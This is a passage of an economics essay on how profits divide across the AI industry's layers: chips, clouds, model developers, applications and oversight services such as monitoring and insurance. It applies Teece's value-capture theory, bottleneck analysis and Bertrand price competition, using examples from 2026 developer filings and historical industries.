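# Who captures the profits of AI, model developers or the firms that control and monitor models, and what that means for safety funding

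## The layers of the AI industry and the theory of who profits from an invention

The artificial intelligence (AI) industry is made up of layers called the AI stack. The stack runs from the makers of computer chips, through the companies that train large AI models, to the firms that build products on those models and the people who use them. A further layer, the oversight layer, consists of products and services that control, monitor, test, audit or insure AI systems.

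It is unclear how profits divide among the layers of the AI industry. This matters for safety because the firms that keep the profits have the most money to spend on preventing accidents, and often the most to lose from one. Economists have studied the same question in older industries since at least the 1980s.

### Who sells what to whom

NVIDIA and AMD design processors that train and run AI models. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, fill data centres with chips and rent out the capacity. Their customers include model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train and sell the most capable ("frontier") models. Developers also buy data from suppliers like Scale AI and Mercor.

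A developer sells its finished model mainly through a chatbot for the public and an API for other firms. The API lets those firms send requests to the model from their own software, and they pay according to how much they use it. Application companies buy this access, add the workflow and specialist knowledge of a trade such as law or accounting, and sell the result to businesses.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map these links among about 9,700 organisations. The layers overlap, because one firm often holds several positions. A cloud company may also train models and distribute applications, and OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot business. The search started from 36 model providers, so coverage is densest around those firms, and private deals do not appear. The map is therefore a poor guide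 to how many oversight businesses exist.

Oversight functions operate at different layers of the AI industry, and more than one kind of company could supply most of them.

| Function | What it does | Where it attaches | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Limits what an AI system can reach or damage if it misbehaves | The computers, accounts and networks where the system runs | Model developer, cloud or security company, customer |
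| Monitoring | Watches requests, outputs and actions for error or misuse | The developer's servers, the application or the customer's network | Model developer, cloud or security company, independent vendor, customer |
| Testing | Looks for dangerous abilities and failures | Before release, and again before a customer puts the system to work | Model developer, independent vendor, customer |
| Audit | Checks controls and records against a standard | During use, or after an incident | Auditor, with the customer's own staff as a partial substitute |
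| Insurance | Pays for losses and sets conditions for cover | A contract with the developer, the application company or the customer | Insurer |

These possible owners have different advantages. The developer can inspect the model's internal workings, which outsiders usually cannot, but it is judging its own product. A cloud or security company may already manage the customer's passwords, permissions and activity logs, so it can add AI monitoring to an existing contract. An independent vendor can cover models from rival developers. Auditors and insurers have little technical access, but companies may need their approval to do business. The customer knows its own data best and often bears the loss. Spending on oversight can therefore become revenue for a model developer, revenue for another firm, or wages for the customer's own compliance staff.

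### Creating value and capturing it

A business creates value when its product is worth more to the buyer than the resources used to make it. Value capture is the part of that surplus the seller keeps as profit.

Suppose an AI product that checks a batch of medical bills is worth $100 to a hospital. Running the model costs $20, running the application costs $5, and the monitoring that the hospital's insurer requires costs another $5. The product costs $30 in total to provide, so it creates $70 of value.

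Who gets the $70 depends on the competition in each layer. If only one model can do the job, while dozens of companies offer equally good applications and monitoring, those companies bid their prices down to about $5 each. The developer can then charge up to $90 and capture the whole $70. If instead five models do the job equally well and the insurer accepts only one monitoring product, the developers undercut one another until they charge about $20, and the monitoring vendor can charge up to $75. If every layer has several equal suppliers, the hospital pays about $30 and keeps the $70. If two layers each have a single supplier, those two suppliers have to bargain over the split.

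The $20 in this example covers only the cost of running the model. A developer that has to sell at that price recovers none of its training costs, so it can create most of the value and still lose money.

### Teece's theory

In 1986 the economist David Teece published a paper on why pioneers so often lose to latecomers. Royal Crown was the first company to sell cola in a can and the first to sell diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi took away its advantage almost at once. Bowmar introduced the pocket calculator but later went out of business. A revised version of the paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, attributes such outcomes to how easily others can copy the invention, when the industry settles on a standard design, and who owns the other things needed to sell it.

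Appropriability is how well an innovator can stop others from copying an innovation, and it depends on the law and on the technology itself. Patents protect new chemical products and simple mechanical inventions fairly well, but rivals can "invent around" many other patents at modest cost, and enforcing a patent is difficult. Secrecy works only if a firm can sell the product without revealing how it works. Unwritten know-how is harder to copy than a published method. Teece calls conditions "tight" when a technology is easy to protect, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, but such conditions are the exception. He calls them "loose" when protection is almost impossible, as with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best solution to a planning problem.

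Timing matters because firms in a young industry compete over what the product should be. After trial and error, the market settles on a dominant design, such as the Model T Ford or the Douglas DC-3 airliner. Competition then shifts to price, volumes rise, and firms invest in specialised equipment. By then, the pioneer may have committed to the wrong design. De Havilland's Comet jet entered service well before Boeing's 707, but it had technical and commercial flaws, and the company had invested too much in it to switch to the winning design. Teece advises innovators who cannot prevent copying to keep the basic design open and stay close to their customers. When prototypes are very expensive, the pioneer is unlikely to end up with the winning design. Training a frontier model is also expensive, but a developer can revise a model far more easily than De Havilland could revise an airframe.

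Once a dominant design exists, complementary assets become critical. A complementary asset is something other than the innovation that a firm needs in order to earn money from it, such as a factory, a sales force or a repair network. Teece sorts these assets by who depends on whom:

- **Generic assets** serve many purposes and need no tailoring. A running-shoe factory uses mostly standard equipment, apart from the moulds for the soles.
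- **Specialised assets** involve dependence in one direction, between the asset and the innovation.
- **Cospecialised assets** involve dependence in both directions. Mazda's rotary engine needed special repair shops, and the repair shops needed the engine.

In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) apply this classification to AI products for professions such as accounting and law. They treat computing power as generic, because anyone can rent it, and a company's own specialist data as specialised. Their cospecialised assets are what they call accountability assets, such as a licensed accountant's signature on work that an AI system helped to produce. Whether computing power is generic depends on the buyer, though. A small application company can rent what it needs from several clouds, but Cen and colleagues, who look at the whole industry, list computing power among the scarce inputs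 that give suppliers power over others.

### When to own an asset and when to contract for it

The theory also implies when an innovator should own its complementary assets. If the innovation is well protected, a contract is enough as long as the assets are generic. Universal Oil Products, for example, developed refining processes and licensed them to petroleum companies, so it did not need to own refineries. Contracts become risky when the assets are specialised, because at least one side must make an investment that is worthless if the relationship breaks down. Ownership is then safer, and the innovator has time to arrange it because the protection keeps imitators out.

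An innovator is in a difficult position when the innovation is easy to copy and depends on a specialised, critical asset that the innovator lacks. Teece advises the innovator to own the asset, or to take a minority stake if cash is short. Contracting for the asset can create a competitor, since the partner already controls it and may learn the technology. But owning the asset doesn't help if imitators can build the same one faster and more cheaply. In the extreme case, where incumbents hold a complete monopoly over the specialised asset and the innovation is unprotected, Teece concludes that the incumbents could take all of the profit.

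An innovator with strong patents can still lose out if someone else has exclusive control of an asset it needs, though Teece thinks this can rarely happen without government help. An oversight rule that requires approval from a short list of auditors, for example, would create such an asset.

### The CT scanner

EMI, a British company best known for records, also made advanced electronics. In the late 1960s its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield produced an image of a slice through a pig's brain. This work led to the computerised tomography (CT) scanner, which builds cross-sectional pictures of the body from X-rays. Teece describes it as the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, and General Electric (GE) began taking orders for a competing machine in 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead to another rival, Technicare, which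 GE soon overtook. In 1979 Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business pushed EMI into a takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries.

In Teece's terms, appropriability was loose because competitors could take a scanner apart and copy its essential features, although courts later upheld some of EMI's patent claims and royalties kept coming in. The complementary assets were specialised because the scanner was more sophisticated than anything hospitals normally operated, so buyers needed training, support and servicing. EMI had no organisation to provide these, could not easily contract for one, and was slow to see that it mattered. GE and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had reputations for reliability and service. Teece thinks EMI could probably have found a partner such as Siemens.

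But from 1977, American hospitals needed government approval to buy expensive equipment, which sharply reduced the market. This rule probably hurt EMI's finances regardless of its service network. The theory accounts for why GE and Technicare overtook EMI in the market that remained, which the rule does not explain.

### Why enabling technologies are harder to profit from

Teece's 1986 theory assumed one invention in one product. He later revised it to cover enabling technologies, which improve over time and make further inventions possible in other firms' products. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018), Teece names AI as an enabling technology and allows that it may become a general-purpose technology, like steam power and electricity. He argues that inventors of such technologies typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value.

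The main illustration is the British company Pilkington, which introduced the float process for making flat glass in 1959. By 1974 the process had cut costs to about 75% below those of the older plate-glass method, and Pilkington had strong patents. Yet it licensed the process for only 6% of revenues, because it was a family firm that could not build factories around the world. Most of the benefit went to other manufacturers and to consumers.

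Inventors struggle to profit from a widely used technology partly because no single company can own the complementary assets for every industry that uses it, and licensees know that the inventor cannot credibly threaten to serve all those markets alone. Selling to other businesses makes it even harder to profit. Teece imagines a patented component that raises what buyers would pay for a phone by $100. The inventor cannot collect anything close to $100, because a licence does not let it charge each user what the component is worth to that user, and it must pursue infringers in court. In the mobile industry of 2014, core communications technologies brought in $40 billion of roughly $3.3 trillion in revenue, or 1.2%. Those figures measure sales, and Teece concedes that the split of profits is harder to determine.

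The comparison with AI is imperfect because Pilkington had to hand its process over to licensees, whereas a developer that sells access can keep its model on computers it controls and also sell directly to consumers. That removes some of the weakness Teece attributes to licensing. Breadth is still a problem, since no model developer can own the sales force, specialist data and regulatory approvals of every industry that uses its models.

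Owning complementary assets does not guarantee success either. In *Profiting from AI*, Pettersson, Björkdahl and Holgersson (2025) studied the telecoms company Ericsson, which spent $130 million over three years on AI for running mobile networks. They found that Ericsson had more difficulty earning new revenue from AI than saving money internally, despite its strong patents, distribution and long customer relationships, because new businesses needed cospecialised assets. The study covers only one company, and one of the researchers works there.

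### Bottlenecks

Teece originally asked about a single innovator. *Benefiting from innovation* (Jacobides, Knudsen and Augier, 2006) examines the structure of the whole sector, which it calls the industry architecture. Jacobides describes this as the rules, roles and relationships behind the division of labour, or "who does what". The architecture in turn shapes who gets the profits. Profit tends to go to the bottleneck, the layer that is scarce and hard to replace.

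The word "bottleneck" can refer to a technical problem or a source of profit. *Value Creation and Capture in a World of Bottlenecks* (Hannah and Eisenhardt, 2016) defines technical bottlenecks as components that hold back a whole system because they are scarce or not good enough. *Bottlenecks, Modules and Dynamic Architectural Capabilities* (Baldwin, 2014) argues that a bottleneck begins as a technical problem, and that a firm earns money from it only after solving it, with the help of property rights and control over the solution. If companies hold back from using AI agents because they cannot supervise them, then oversight is a technical bottleneck. Whether a vendor with a good solution can profit from it depends on whether the vendor can stop others from offering the same thing.

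The personal computer shows how a bottleneck can move. IBM launched its PC in 1981 using ordinary technology, including an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system. It published technical information so that other firms could write software, and by mid-1983 there were at least 3,000 hardware and software products for the machine. In his early account, Teece attributes IBM's success to its complementary assets, above all its name. But the same openness let other companies build compatible machines, and assembling PCs became a business with very thin profits. In Teece's 2018 account, the privileged position belongs to Microsoft and Intel, whose components were hard to replace. Jacobides and Tae examine such shifts in *Kingpins, Bottlenecks, and Value Dynamics Along a Sector*, using each segment's share of the computer industry's stock market value. They describe their evidence as exploratory.

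A firm can spend heavily without becoming a bottleneck. American mobile networks invested enormous sums in each new generation of equipment, but several national networks competed for the same customers. In 2016 Teece identified the operating systems of Apple and Google as the bottlenecks. Google gave Android away to phone makers, which competed on price while Google earned money from advertising. A firm can thus protect its profits by encouraging competition in the layers next to it.

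Carmakers defended their position differently, partly by managing the customer's experience and guaranteeing quality. Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae (2015) found that this helped carmakers keep control of their sector, and its value, even with many suppliers involved. In AI, a model developer, an application company or an oversight vendor could try to act as the guarantor.

### A test for each layer

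These ideas lead to three questions that can be asked of any layer of the AI stack:

1. **How easily can others copy it?** The useful evidence is how long a rival takes to match the product and what that costs. Legal protection is only part of the answer.
2. **How many suppliers does it have?** What counts is the number that buyers would actually accept. Twenty monitoring companies are no competition to one another if an insurer recognises only one.
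3. **Can the other layers do without it?** A product may be unique and still optional. If customers can drop it, build it themselves or use a feature they already have, its seller has little power over price.

A layer that is hard to copy, has few suppliers and is necessary to the others can keep a large share of the profits. EMI's scanner was easy to copy, and the number of suppliers soon rose. GE and Technicare had service organisations that took a long time to build, and hospitals could not run the machines without support.

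A firm that the test identifies as able to charge a high price may not do so. ARM, the British company whose designs are inside nearly all smartphone processors, would be costly to replace, yet Teece notes that it kept its royalties fairly low because its licensees were under price pressure. The answers also change over time, as IBM found. For oversight, the third answer can change especially fast, because a new law or new insurance terms could make an optional product compulsory.

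## The view that frontier model developers keep the profits

Model developers could keep a large share of the industry's profits if frontier models are hard to match, few firms can afford to build them, and customers have no cheaper way to get the same work done. People who hold this view accept that each model loses its value quickly, but they expect the profits to go to the firms that keep releasing better ones. Its advocates include developers and their investors, who benefit when others accept it.

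### Why customers pay for the best model

Suppose the hospital that uses AI to check its medical bills can now choose between two models. The newest model's work is worth $100 per batch. Last year's model misses more errors, so its work is worth $70, but several companies sell it for $5. The application and monitoring cost $10 with either model. The hospital gains $55 per batch with the older model, so the developer of the newest model can charge up to $35 before the hospital prefers the older one. Running the newest model costs $20, which leaves the developer up to $15 for training costs and profit.

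If the older model became free, the developer's maximum price would fall only from $35 to $30. Cheap old models therefore do little harm to a developer that stays ahead. An equally good rival does far more harm, because it pushes the price down towards the $20 running cost.

Small differences in quality matter most in long jobs. If a job takes 100 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of jobs, while one that is right 98% of the time finishes about 13%. Companies that give long jobs to AI agents may therefore pay a lot for a slightly better model.

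Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the filing, gives revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. This growth fits the view that developers keep the profits, but a general rise in demand for AI could also explain it.

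The third quarter is more informative because Anthropic's relative position changed. Its revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by only 45% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were worse in practical use relative to those of OpenAI and others. He also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. If quality was the main cause, customers pay for the best model but move their spending within months when another model becomes better. Switching is easy because 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from usage-based charges. Many large customers also reportedly have no long-term contract, according to Peterson (2026) in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*

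The staying-ahead argument requires only modest protection against imitation. Secrecy only has to delay rivals until the developer finishes its next model, and patents hardly matter.

### The cost of reaching the frontier

A newcomer would need a great deal of money before its first sale. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on computing for model research and development in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026). The company plans to spend as much as $567 billion on computing, including agreements worth about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, by Huxiu's figures, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX. A newcomer also cannot rent the capacity that Anthropic has reserved.

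High costs limit the number of competitors even when everyone knows how to build a model, so this argument holds under loose appropriability. But high costs do not guarantee a profit. Suppose developers together earn $100 billion a year after the cost of running their models, and each must spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier. Four firms with equal shares would make $5 billion each. A fifth would bring everyone's profit to zero, and price competition could do so before a fifth entered.

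The barrier also depends on customers continuing to want frontier models. Matching last year's performance gets cheaper as training methods improve, so an entrant content to sell good-enough models faces much lower costs. Garfinkle describes a company tied to enormous computing costs in a market that could still become commoditised. High costs also don't deter companies that are already rich and own data centres.

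### Closing the loop

A developer might escape this competition by using its AI to speed up its own research. "Closing the loop" means reaching recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that this is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. OpenAI similarly wants to build an automated AI researcher.

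AI already does part of the work of developing AI. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude, the company's AI, produced more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (reported in Fortune, 2026). Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But eight times as much code will not produce eight times as much progress if researchers are waiting for computers to run their experiments.

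Whether faster research widens a lead depends on who gets the faster tools. A developer six months ahead of its rival might build a model that makes research four times as fast. If it keeps the model to itself, then in the six months before the rival has an equivalent, it makes as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. Once the rival speeds up too, it is still six months behind, but that gap now represents four times as much improvement, so customers have more reason to pay for the leader's product.

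If the leader instead sells the research model as soon as it is ready, both firms speed up together. The rival then needs only about six weeks to make the progress that originally put the leader six months ahead. The plan to close the loop therefore assumes tight appropriability, meaning that the developer keeps its strongest research model, and the methods it discovers with that model, away from competitors. The developer also has to close the loop first, which is presumably why the company fears losing to rivals.

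Anthropic also treats recursive self-improvement as a danger. Huxiu counts it among the safety risks in the prospectus, and Favaro and Clark called for an industrywide pause in AI development. A company that believed recursive self-improvement was both commercially valuable and dangerous would have a commercial reason to pursue it quickly, even while wanting the whole industry to slow down.

### Who owns the complementary assets

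In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply Teece's theory to AI and expect a concentrated market. They argue that neither intellectual property nor secrecy will keep capable entrants out for long, but that incumbents will stay in control because they hold the complementary assets. Newcomers would build applications on top of the incumbents' models, much as app makers do on smartphones.

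Azoulay and colleagues begin their case on appropriability with the weakness of patents. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and much AI research is too abstract to patent. Secrecy works better, because a developer can hide its training data and its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and because much of the skill is craft knowledge learned on the job. Azoulay and colleagues consider this protection fairly tight for now, but they expect it to weaken as skilled staff become more numerous and change employers.

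Models can also leak. In March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access to its Llama model, the weights appeared online. Other developers produced a series of variants within a month, and by the end of the year 30% of the new language models from startups and academic groups descended from Llama. Yet customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders who had the leaked model still lacked the means to train the next one or serve it to millions of people.

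Azoulay and colleagues list six complementary assets:

- computing capacity
- systems for running models and delivering them to users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks for measuring performance
- non-public training data
- feedback from users that improves the model

The cost of these assets has risen quickly. In 2024, for example, Meta planned to assemble 350,000 advanced NVIDIA chips, worth about $10 billion. Two years later, Anthropic spent nearly that much on research computing in six months.

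A developer that already has systems for testing models and handling complaints may be able to satisfy regulators at lower cost than an entrant can, and customers may trust it more. Strict safety rules could therefore strengthen the leading developers, much as concentration among web service providers increased after the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR. On this view, developers own much of the business of oversight, which helps protect their profits.

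These assets favour Google more clearly than OpenAI or Anthropic. Google has its own chips and cloud service, and it can distribute its model through its Chrome browser. A stand-alone developer has to get much of this from other firms, some of which sell competing models. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register's observation that Anthropic gets much of its computing power from competitors. One of these is SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic is worth $1.25 billion a month, and either side can cancel it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

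This dependence already costs developers money. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, and Peterson reports that fees took about 16% of those sales. OpenAI must pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. Some cloud companies also own shares in the developers they supply, which gives them another way to profit from a developer's success.

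Events since 2024 have only partly followed the prediction. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, June 2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, largely because it had focused early on business customers. Stand-alone developers have thus taken the lead by renting assets that Azoulay and colleagues expected incumbents to guard, probably because several cloud companies want their business, which gives developers some bargaining power. Axios warned that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting, since Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion.

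Azoulay and colleagues also allowed for an exception to their forecast, in which a large "rogue" firm might give its models away to help its other businesses, as Google did with Android. Meta was then the obvious candidate. Such a firm would lower the price of models without needing to earn anything from them.

### Income beyond selling access

Developers are also looking for ways to earn more than a fee for each use of a model. If AI helps discover a successful drug, the fees for running the model will be tiny compared with the drug's sales. A developer could instead charge when the work succeeds, license its technology, take a royalty on the drug or own part of the company that sells it.

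Peterson searched 61 public documents for such arrangements. The motive is partly financial, since by his calculation OpenAI and Anthropic would together need between $733 billion and $2.79 trillion in annual revenue within ten years to support their spring 2026 valuations. The companies have disclosed far more about some arrangements than others.

| Arrangement | Possible income for the developer | What was public by October 2026 |
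|---|---|---|
| Advertising at OpenAI | Payments from advertisers | OpenAI reported a pilot earning at an annual rate above $100 million |
| OpenAI Deployment Company, which helps businesses adopt AI | Profits as majority owner | OpenAI announced its control; the press reported a minimum return of 17.5% for outside investors |
| Thrive Holdings, which has accounting and IT businesses | Return on an ownership stake | OpenAI announced the stake but not its size or its share of profits |
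| Anthropic's services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs | Return on an ownership stake | The press reported a minority stake and a commitment of about $300 million; Anthropic's release gave no terms |
| Laboratory product from OpenAI's work with Ginkgo Bioworks | Possibly a royalty | Ginkgo sells the product; neither company has published any entitlement for OpenAI |
| Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology startup | Possibly income from discoveries | The press reported that Anthropic bought it; no drug candidate or outside royalty is known |
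| Licences and payment by outcome in science | Licence fees, or payment when the work succeeds | OpenAI's finance chief proposed them in January 2026 |

Advertising is the only entry with reported revenue. Developers do have ownership in service businesses, but the available terms do not show how much profit would reach them. Service work also needs many people. Even a business as large as the consulting firm Accenture would supply only about 3% of the annual cash flow that either developer would need in Peterson's more demanding calculation.

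The scientific route is the least certain, but it is attractive in Teece's terms because patents protect drugs better than models. A developer with a stake in a drug would own part of something much harder to copy. In the Ginkgo project, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that Ginkgo's automated laboratory carried out, and together they cut the cost of producing one protein by 40%. Ginkgo, which had the laboratory, sells the resulting product. Drug companies would have a similar advantage, because they know how to run clinical trials, win approval and sell medicines.

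A developer can keep more of the income by doing this work itself. Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind spun out, has its own drug candidates, but it must bear the costs of testing them and the risk that they fail. Partners can also stop depending on the developer. The robotics company Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI in 2025 because it wanted models built around its own robots.

### Do leads last long enough?

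Critics reply that leads are short and methods spread fast. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and competitors can learn a good deal by using a developer's product. A developer may therefore have only months to recover the cost of each model.

The best reply is that rivals mostly gain knowledge of the leader's previous model. To use that knowledge, a rival still needs computing capacity, experienced staff and data, and by the time it has trained an equivalent model, the leader may have a better one. Llama's leak and the growth of closed models since then are consistent with this. A short lead can also be worth a lot if progress is fast enough. A six-month lead would matter more if AI research sped up fourfold than it did when models improved slowly.

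This reply is convincing for the frontier developers as a group, but weaker for any one of them, because its frontier rivals have the same advantages. In the hospital example, two developers' models might both be far better than last year's, but if the hospital considers them equally good, the developers will still compete the price down towards $20. Anthropic's third quarter was a mild case of this. Its revenue grew more slowly, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it returned to an operating loss. Developers can keep the profits only if the leading models differ in ways that customers will pay for, or if one developer gets well ahead of the rest.

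## The view that models become a commodity and profits move to other layers

A commodity is a product that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it, such as wheat or electricity. If frontier models become commodities, customers will choose among them on price, and developers will struggle to recover the cost of training. The profits could then go to the suppliers of computing capacity or to the firms that use the models, or customers could keep most of the value.

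Narayanan and Kapur give the fullest version of this view in *Up the Stack*, an essay from July 2026. They predict that selling access to models will become a low-profit business, but that developers will probably avoid low profits by selling something else.

### Price competition between identical products

The argument rests on Joseph Bertrand's model of price competition. Suppose two developers sell equally good models for checking the hospital's bills. Running either model costs $20 per batch, and both developers charge $35. If one cuts its price to $34, it wins every customer and earns $14 on all the batches instead of $15 on half of them. The other then has a reason to charge $33. The undercutting stops only when the price reaches $20, the marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit). Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit.

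Training costs do not stop the price from falling, because the developer has already spent that money and is better off selling at $21 than losing the sale.

The paradox doesn't occur in most real markets because at least one of its conditions fails. Narayanan and Kapur think the market for model access meets those conditions unusually well, partly because of open-weight models, which anyone can run because their developers publish the weights.

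| Condition | Why Narayanan and Kapur think it holds | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Products are alike | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stay close together on public benchmarks, and open-weight models are good enough for more and more uses | One developer gets well ahead |
| Sellers have similar costs | Methods spread quickly, so developers spend similar amounts to reach the same quality | One developer gets much cheaper computing, for example from its own chips |
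| No seller has a captive region | Any developer can serve the whole market | Computing shortages, or governments that exclude some suppliers |
| Prices move freely, without collusion | Models just behind the frontier would undercut a cartel | The cheaper models fall too far behind |
| Switching is cheap | Routing software lets a customer change models with little work | Stored memory, custom workflows and long contracts |

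Computing shortages matter because a developer with no spare capacity gains nothing by undercutting its rivals. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects scarce computing to keep developers' margins high. Narayanan and Kapur reply that new data centres and more efficient software will end the scarcity.

Some evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of its tokens, the small pieces of text that developers count to measure usage. Their average price was $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Few buyers would have paid that premium if they thought the models were identical. *State of AI* (2026), which also analysed OpenRouter, found that closed models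 kept their pricing power for the most valuable tasks.

By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, although their usage was still growing. The earlier figure covered all closed models, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the shift is large. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that the data omit large companies with negotiated contracts, and that companies that have tested a model in their own systems probably switch more slowly.

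### Six older industries

Narayanan and Kapur also studied six industries that required heavy investment: railways, electricity, telecommunications, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the first four, the firms that built the capacity ended up with thin margins or went bankrupt, while most of the value went to the businesses that used it.

Early American railways did well while demand exceeded capacity, but as the network matured, competition reduced their margins and many failed. Telecommunications capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years during the fibre boom of the late 1990s. Prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2–4% of revenue as net profit, often too little to match the returns their investors could expect elsewhere.

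Cloud computing and chip manufacturing are the exceptions. Cloud companies made it hard for customers to leave by offering services that customers build their systems around, charging them to move data out, and signing them to spending commitments. TSMC became almost the only manufacturer of the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that an infrastructure business needs either a near-monopoly or the features that make business software profitable. Software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades because copying a program costs nothing, switching is hard for customers, and a program stays useful for years. A model, by contrast, costs money every time someone uses it, and a better one may replace it within months.

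Six cases are a small sample, and two of them did not become commodities. Those two are also layers of the AI stack that model developers buy from, so the history gives at least as much reason to expect profits to move down to chips and clouds as up to applications.

### Could developers make it up in volume?

Narayanan and Kapur argue that high sales won't make up for thin margins in AI. They take an estimate that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, and assume five years to recover it and a net margin of 5%. Recovering $4 trillion would take $800 billion in profit a year, which requires $16 trillion in annual revenue at that margin. Recovering $8 trillion would require $32 trillion in annual revenue, about a quarter of the world economy.

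The division is right, but net margin is the wrong figure. A company calculates net profit after subtracting the cost of its equipment, usually by spreading the purchase price over several years. A firm with a 5% net margin has already recovered that year's share of the investment, so dividing by net margin counts the investment twice. Suppose electricity, staff and other running costs take 50% of revenue and equipment takes 45%, leaving 5% as profit. Recovering $800 billion a year would then require about $1.8 trillion in revenue, and recovering $1.6 trillion would require about $3.6 trillion. Both sums are enormous, but far below a quarter of the world economy.

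The original figures hold if developers earn only 5% before paying for equipment. Bertrand competition could push earnings that low, because once the data centres are built, firms will accept any price above their running costs.

Narayanan and Kapur expect this squeeze when larger training runs stop producing much better models. Until then, developers have to keep spending on the next model, and the forecast is hard to test because we can't infer much about the long run from a profitable quarter or a loss. The squeeze could happen even if demand is huge. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI to be as transformative as the industrial revolution and think falling prices could increase total spending.

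### Moving up the stack

Developers can avoid selling a commodity by selling products built on their models. ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, are early examples. The next step is software that works with a company's own records, and developers are also sending engineers to redesign customers' work around AI. The most ambitious product is the "digital worker", an AI agent that joins a team and takes on whatever tasks arise. Narayanan and Kapur say that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is perhaps the first such product from a major developer. Digital workers would compete for the money companies spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software.

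These products are more profitable if customers find it hard to leave. Suppose the hospital could buy either of two equally good models for $20 per batch, but has built its billing procedures around one of them. If switching would cost the equivalent of $10 per batch, the developer of that model can charge up to $30. But competing developers can anticipate this and may offer discounts to win the hospital first, which would offset part of the later profit.

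Lock-in can come from the documents, past conversations and custom procedures that an AI product accumulates, which are difficult to transfer. It can also come from contracts with prepaid credits or multi-year commitments. Staff may lose the skill to do the work unaided, or get used to one product's way of working. Some users become attached to a model, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested its removal. A digital worker would combine many of these effects, and Narayanan and Kapur warn that it could become an employee that a company "effectively cannot" fire.

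Established software companies have an advantage here. Much of the data a digital worker needs sits in systems run by firms such as Salesforce and SAP, and Microsoft and Google can add AI to software that businesses already buy. Even for these companies, progress has been slow. Microsoft had sold 20 million paid seats of its 365 Copilot assistant by April 2026, only about 4% of its commercial seats, according to Ray's *What the Hyperscaler Race Teaches Managers About AI Strategy*. Ray attributes this to companies needing to redesign their work before the assistant becomes worth paying for.

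Charging for results is also harder than charging for usage. If a developer earns a fee for each customer complaint it resolves, the client has a reason to combine several problems into one complaint, and the developer has a reason to mark complaints as resolved without fixing the problems.

Consumer subscriptions provide an early test of whether developers can keep customers by selling finished products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, rather than raw access to a model. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card payments from 174 million American consumers and found that the major AI services kept only 20–45% of their paying customers from one year to the next, less than many other kinds of subscription. Switching rose around major model releases, and consumers increasingly treated the services as substitutes. Moving up one layer, from models to products, has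 therefore not been enough to hold consumers. Narayanan and Kapur base their forecast on business customers, whom the study leaves out, and businesses have more data and procedures to move when they switch.

A developer that moves up the stack to provide a digital worker is also well placed to manage the worker's permissions and record what it does, so it could sell containment and monitoring in the same contract. A customer who cannot easily leave would have less power to insist on an independent monitor.

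### The open-weight argument

Grogan (2026) goes further, arguing in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that developers have already lost their advantage and that the profits go to cloud companies and to the firms that fit AI into customers' operations.

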